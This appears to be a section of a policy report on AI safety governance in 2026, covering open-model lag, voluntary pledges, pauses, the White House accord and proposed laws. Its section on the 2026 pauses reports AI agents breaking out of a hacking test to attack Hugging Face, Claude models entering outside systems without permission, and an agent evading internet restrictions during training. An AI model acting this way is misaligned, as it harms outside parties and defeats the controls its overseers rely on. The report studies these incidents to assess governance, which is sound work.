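If the leading firm withholds a dangerous capability, the public gets it when the first developer willing to publish catches up. As with the free driver, one developer can therefore decide for everyone. Suppose four developers reach the capability in months 0, 3, 6 and 12. If the first holds back and the second publishes, the delay is three months, whatever the third and fourth do. The delay is 12 months only if the first three all hold back and the fourth publishes.

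According to Raschka's figures, Amazon Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind the closed leaders on 3 December. If Moonshot had kept Kimi K3.1 Pro private, open models would have lagged by at most 177 days on that date instead of 93. Moonshot's restraint would have added less than three months to the lag on that date, unless Amazon had also held back.

Z.ai's *GLM-5.3* page says the model's skill at cyberattacks "developed faster than we expected" during training. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August the company delayed releasing the weights for two weeks while it strengthened safeguards and gave selected security partners access. Z.ai admitted that it would have no control over the model after release. By contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their models with the strongest cyberattack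 skills, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

The measured lag is only a rough guide to what restraint achieves, since nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Companies keep their weights private largely to protect their business, so most of the lag would probably exist even if none of them worried about misuse. As Raschka notes, labs may also have had a capability before they sold it, which would make the true lag longer. Withholding a model can slow rivals by denying them outputs to learn from, but announcing that a program is too dangerous to publish can also encourage people to copy it, as may have happened with GPT-2.

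### The case for open release

Despite its warnings, AISI lists benefits of open models. Users can keep their data private and adapt the model to their work, and no company can change or withdraw their copy. Some safety research requires access to the weights.

Open release also stops a few companies from deciding who may use a powerful technology and monitoring how people use it. Clearview had that kind of control. According to the *New Statesman*, when a Texas detective helping Hill uploaded her photograph, the company phoned him within seconds to ask why he was searching for a *New York Times* reporter.

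Defenders can use open models too. Axios reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used the open model GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in involving OpenAI's models, after safeguards stopped leading American models from helping. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit, calls this overstated, saying that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

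Axios mentions an automated attack on Taiwan's government that used open-source AI agents. But criminals and spies have also used closed models, so such attacks do not show how much harm open release adds.

### Whether defenders use the time

Papadatos's hospital example is a good argument for delay if the hospital or its software suppliers use the extra months to improve security. There is little evidence that defenders do this. Z.ai claims that its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. This suggests that early access can help defenders, but the figure comes from the developer, and finding a flaw is only the first step towards repairing it.

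A security fix can help attackers until users install it. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A six-month delay may be long enough for a browser that updates itself every few weeks, but far too short for hospital equipment that nobody has updated in years.

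Encryption may take longer still to fix. In December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the American government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. On 2 December the government advised moving immediately to newer standards that the findings don't affect. Here the warning reached people who could act on it. But replacing encryption across the internet will probably take years, and if open models stay only months behind, other people may find the same weaknesses before the work is finished.

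## What AI companies promised and did

Frontier developers compete fiercely and are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another, so their promises are a good natural test of whether voluntary restraint survives competition. We can learn less from them about misuse, because the people who might misuse a model have promised nothing.

### The main pledges

| Pledge | Who made it | Main terms |
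|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI at first; 16 companies by July 2024 | Test models before release, protect unreleased weights from theft, report what models can do, help people recognise AI-made content |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul, May 2024 | 16 companies at first, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Mistral, Samsung and Zhipu (now Z.ai) | Publish a safety policy with thresholds for intolerable risk, and stop if the risk cannot be kept below them |
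| Companies' own safety policies, since September 2023 | 12 companies by the end of 2025 | Specific protections once a model reaches specific abilities |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia | Internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee |

The 2023 commitments called for care but never required companies to stop, and Longterm Wiki notes that they were not legally binding. The Seoul text was stricter. Its signatories promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below their thresholds, although each company set its own.

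Most company policies consist of if-then commitments, which Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) explains. If a model can do a certain dangerous thing, such as guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, the company must have certain protections in place or delay the model. People who disagree about when AI will become dangerous can still agree on such a rule.

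These policies had visible effects in 2025. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks, and Anthropic added protections against misuse and theft when it released Claude Opus 4. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) treats the extra safeguards as an implicit admission that the risks are real, but objects that private companies should not be the only ones deciding what is safe enough. Both companies still released their models, so these cases are evidence that a policy can improve safeguards, but not that it can stop a release.

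### How well companies kept their word

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies that signed the commitments. They turned the eight commitments into a detailed list of criteria and looked for public evidence that each company met the criteria. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

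A company that protects its weights well but says nothing about it would also score zero, and it may have good reasons not to reveal its defences to potential thieves. The scores therefore measure disclosure better than conduct, but outsiders still cannot rely on a promise they cannot check.

For the December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, a panel of experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators, from risk assessment to information sharing. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five (xAI, Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba) a D or D−. No company got higher than a D for its plans to keep control of AI that surpasses humans. The grades reflect the experts' judgement of public documents and of answers to a questionnaire, which some companies did not return. The institute campaigns against superintelligence, so it is not neutral, but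 its ranking is broadly plausible.

The Seoul signatories promised to publish their policies by a summit in Paris in February 2025. xAI had only a draft by the deadline and published its full policy in August. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, weeks before it published a safety report on the model. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promise. Google denied this, and the promise was worded vaguely enough to support either position.

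Labelling AI-made pictures is useful even if only half of companies do it, but one thief who copies a dangerous model's weights can give them to everyone.

### Exceptions for careless rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety policy to say "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

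Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed it to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped that promise for cases where it has no significant lead over its competitors. It reasoned that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their influence and their ability to do safety research at the frontier.

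This argument is a more respectable form of "someone will do it anyway", and it also fails if a second dangerous system would add much to the harm. OpenAI's conditions address this problem on paper, but OpenAI would be judging whether they were met while it was losing customers to the rival.

Conditional promises also become less dependable as the number of rivals grows. Suppose each rival has a 95% chance of keeping its safeguards for a year, independently of the others. With four rivals, there is about a 19% chance that at least one drops its safeguards and triggers the exception. With ten, the chance is about 40%. If every company has such an exception, one careless company can lead all the others to weaken their safeguards.

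A conditional promise to slow down is exactly what AI companies need if each would hold back once it was sure of the others. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a programmer's blog post, is too dismissive when it recalls an Anthropic pledge to slow down if every rival did the same and calls it "a pledge that never has to be kept", because one of them never will. But companies also need a way to check on one another, and neither OpenAI's policy nor Anthropic's supplied one.

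### The pauses of 2026

The changes to these policies might suggest that no developer would hold back alone. In 2026 two of them did so several times:

| When | Who | What it held back | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic | General release of Mythos | Concern about cyberattacks |
| August | OpenAI | Some training for two weeks, and its largest planned training run until 28 August | Its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July |
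| August | Anthropic | Riskier training environments, for several weeks | Its models had broken into outside systems during tests |
| September | OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | An agent had got round internet restrictions during training |
| September | OpenAI | Planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised tasks |
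| November | Anthropic | Start of training for its next model, by at least six weeks | Work on security and alignment |

The attack on Hugging Face was the most serious of these incidents. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when they broke out of the test. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in the attack. Anthropic has reported four cases of Claude models entering other organisations' systems without permission, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

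Four of the six pauses followed an incident or a bad test result at the company itself. A company whose agents attack strangers can expect lawsuits and bad publicity, and a similar incentive may explain why Responsible Care reduced accidents but not pollution. In November, California sued OpenAI, citing the Hugging Face attack and alleging that the company had misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing models without necessary safeguards (Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree On Development*). This kind of restraint is useful against visible, embarrassing accidents, but it is less likely to prevent the first serious one.

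These pauses were short and didn't bind anybody else. About seven weeks after news broke that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the programmer Willison (2026) was already discussing a newer model, Astra 6.2, on 17 November. OpenAI may have fixed the problem in that time, but it had not given up the capability for long. Meanwhile, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

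### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, although no incident forced it to, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by then. Its CEO, Amodei (2026), still thinks that stopping AI development altogether is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he now wants to slow down enough for safety work to keep up. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving over 100 more. Smaller research projects continue.

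Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead, so a delay that long could be a considerable sacrifice for the company. It may not slow the whole field by six weeks, though. If Anthropic is one month ahead of the next company, a six-week delay holds back the frontier by at most one month, and if Anthropic is behind, the delay doesn't hold back the frontier at all.

Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can tell when training really starts. The company told investors about the delay in October, before it listed its shares, and released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before the listing. The blogger still believes that Anthropic postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. This modest form of verification comes from securities law rather than from the pledge.

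Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model in research meant to make later models more capable. Safety and security research is exempt. Amodei wants a law requiring all frontier developers to wait 60 to 90 days. The purpose is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors without human involvement.

A fixed wait matters most when development is fastest. If each new model must help build the next, a 90-day wait allows at most about four generations a year, however quickly the machines work. A 14-day wait allows up to 26, which is hardly a limit. The effect would also depend on who decides what counts as safety research, since knowing how to control a model can often make it more useful too.

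### One accord with two names

The pauses bound only the companies that made them. The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is a joint promise, and it is the same text as the "joint commitment" discussed in some of the commentary in October. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* reports that the document's own title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The White House published it as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", the name used in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

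Each company that signed the accord agreed to monitor what its models can do and to make sure they do not hack other systems. An internal team, an independent auditor and a board committee will check that these controls work. The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards. President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new legal duties. It does not limit how capable a model may be or require anyone to stop.

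The outside auditor judges whether a company's controls "are operating as intended", but could have no say over whether those controls are good enough. Responsible Care's auditors did something similar when they certified management systems, with no discernible effect on emissions or accidents.

The government has also kept its own arrangements for reviewing frontier models private. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the largest developers met officials at the White House in August to clear up confusion about regulation. *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) argues that the public cannot hold the government to account for a framework it cannot read. Secrecy also makes it hard for other developers to follow the same rules.

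### A common limit on capability

On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on limits that they are "committed to not crossing" until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. This is the proposal that comes closest to binding rivals. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI backs common AI development limits with ‘perplexity’ as key safety metric*, he expects AI to drive major advances in training methods as soon as 2027 and fears that safety work will not keep up.

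He suggests basing the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A model that gave two correct tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, the same as if it had chosen between four equally likely tokens each time. Lower perplexity is better, so a limit would forbid developers from going below a certain value.

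A limit on perplexity would be clearer than the vague thresholds of the Seoul commitments, because perplexity is a single number that is hard to dispute once everyone uses the same text. But training after the initial stage can make a model much better at hacking or research without lowering its perplexity, so a company could stay within the limit and still build something dangerous. The test text would have to stay secret, or developers could train on it. Exact scores would also show how close the race is, which is dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model, so an inspector should report only whether a company had crossed the limit.

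The larger gaps are political. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* notes that Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be or when it should start. He suggested that one milestone for going further might be a successor to today's method of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning. But International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) points out that nobody has settled how to measure such a milestone or who would verify it.

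Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supports the idea and thinks it could advance the standards promised in the accord, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*. On 30 November, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence may surpass humans (UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026)). Alexandr Wang of Meta has called for urgent progress on safety and doubts that people could keep control of unconstrained self-improvement. But by early December, no rival had publicly agreed to a specific number.

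Employees have also pressed for a slower pace, in an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". A letter cannot bind an employer, but the signatories have some influence because skilled researchers are scarce. Amodei describes this influence at Anthropic, where he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them. He says those companies almost always become more interested in it. This "race to the top" seems plausible for practices that require little sacrifice, but is less likely to persuade a company to give up its lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that a company that races ahead to set a good example also induces others to race.

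### A standards body and the antitrust problem

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed setting up an industry body to test advanced models before release. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, traces the talks to a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Hassabis would base the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. In September, Elon Musk suggested that American companies and three or four leading Chinese ones test one another's models.

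FINRA is private but not really voluntary. Federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join, a government agency supervises FINRA, and FINRA can bar people from the business. A body without such powers would be closer to Responsible Care in its early years. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour by themselves. Somebody also has to set standards, pass on the results of failed tests and require fixes. The nuclear operators' institute had some of this backing from its regulator.

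Antitrust law is a further obstacle. The Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and American courts are very suspicious of rivals who agree to produce less. A promise not to train models beyond a certain point might look like such an agreement. Good intentions may not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding, and rejected its argument that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings.

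The antitrust risk is much lower for shared tests and technical standards, which courts usually judge by weighing their benefits against their effect on competition. Companies can also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan, and Congress can grant an exemption. The accord probably doesn't need an exemption, because controls and audits do not limit output. A common capability limit would be much safer legally if a statute imposed it, so the legal doubt strengthens the case for binding rules, although companies may also use the doubt as an excuse not to agree on anything.

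### What the law already requires

By late 2026, several laws covered part of what the companies had promised voluntarily.

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers of the most capable ones must assess and reduce severe risks, protect the models and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to restrict or withdraw a model. Companies can show they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but the law applies to both.

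California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety policy, follow it and report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. A company can be fined up to $1 million per violation. That is tiny for a company like Anthropic, which raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares, according to UA.News, though a lawsuit would also bring unwelcome publicity. The bigger weakness is that each company writes its own policy, and has a reason to promise less if it can be punished for breaking a strict promise but not for making a weak one.

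New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, and an Illinois law add requirements for frontier developers in those states. These laws may not last in their present form, because the Trump administration has proposed that federal law override state AI laws, according to a machine-written summary of AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). The Democrats' victories in the November midterm elections make stricter federal rules more likely to reach a vote, but Trump still opposes broad limits on AI development.

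### Who wants binding rules

Trump says that AI companies should police themselves. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord a significant positive step that should give people more confidence in the technology. The Cato Institute sees the accord as positive in many ways, but thinks it leaves questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. One argument for voluntary rules, made for if-then commitments in the Carnegie Endowment paper, is that they let companies try out methods before governments make them compulsory. The accord's signatories accept that lawmakers may later turn their promises into law.

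Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complains that Amodei thinks a lot about how to control AI but never about how to control the officials who could switch it off. He also suspects that rules written for companies with many lawyers would keep newcomers out. This is a reasonable suspicion, since strict standards could help established DNA suppliers in the same way. But Amodei's proposals apply only to companies at or near the frontier of AI, where competing already takes enormous sums of money.

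The unusual feature of this debate is how many of the companies now ask for law. OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives that would require frontier developers to take in outside evaluators. Anthropic has already begun working with such evaluators voluntarily. In 2025 Amodei argued that companies' willingness to disclose risks might change as their models became more powerful, so the law might have to preserve it (CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*). He now proposes five elements for a federal law:

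- risk assessments when a company starts to train a frontier model or use it internally, as well as before release;
- tests and audits by the government or by approved third parties;
- independent evaluators with nearly the same access as employees;
- the waiting period of 60 to 90 days;
- power for the authorities to stop training or release if a model's safeguards do not match its abilities.

He wants states to remain free to go further in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz, who often criticises Anthropic, agrees on both points.

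As early as 2023, Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI proposed that all frontier developers pause whenever one of them found a dangerous ability in a model. In Marketplace's *You realized the AI you're creating may be dangerous. Now what?* he suggested that developers could use the same auditor, whose contracts would require them to pause. He was not keen on a purely voluntary version and expected that governments would eventually have to enforce it. His scheme would be a considerable improvement on the pauses of 2026, because one company's incident would stop its rivals too.

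Wheeler, in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, also wants rules that direct companies' decisions towards the public interest. Fauchet (2026), in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, argues that even a national law would be largely symbolic if China and Europe followed different rules. That overstates the problem, since American companies lead the field and a law that slowed them would gain some time. How much time would depend on how far behind Chinese developers are. Amodei usually puts the gap at six to 12 months, but it is smaller than that if recent measurements of open models are right.

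### People outside the pledges

None of the accord's six signatories is a Chinese developer. Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments under its old name but published the weights of GLM-5.3. Moonshot, which released Kimi K3, signed neither pledge. Open models trail closed ones by only a few months, so a capability that all six signatories withheld could still become public fairly soon.

The pledges can restrain criminals and terrorists only through the control a developer keeps over a model on its own servers. If someone stole the model's weights, the developer would lose that control. Protecting weights was the commitment companies scored worst on in 2025, and Anthropic gives it as a main reason for its delay. The company has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, according to UA.News, and now trains its most sensitive models on isolated computers. A single remaining vulnerability may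 be enough for a theft, and nobody outside the company knows how many there are.
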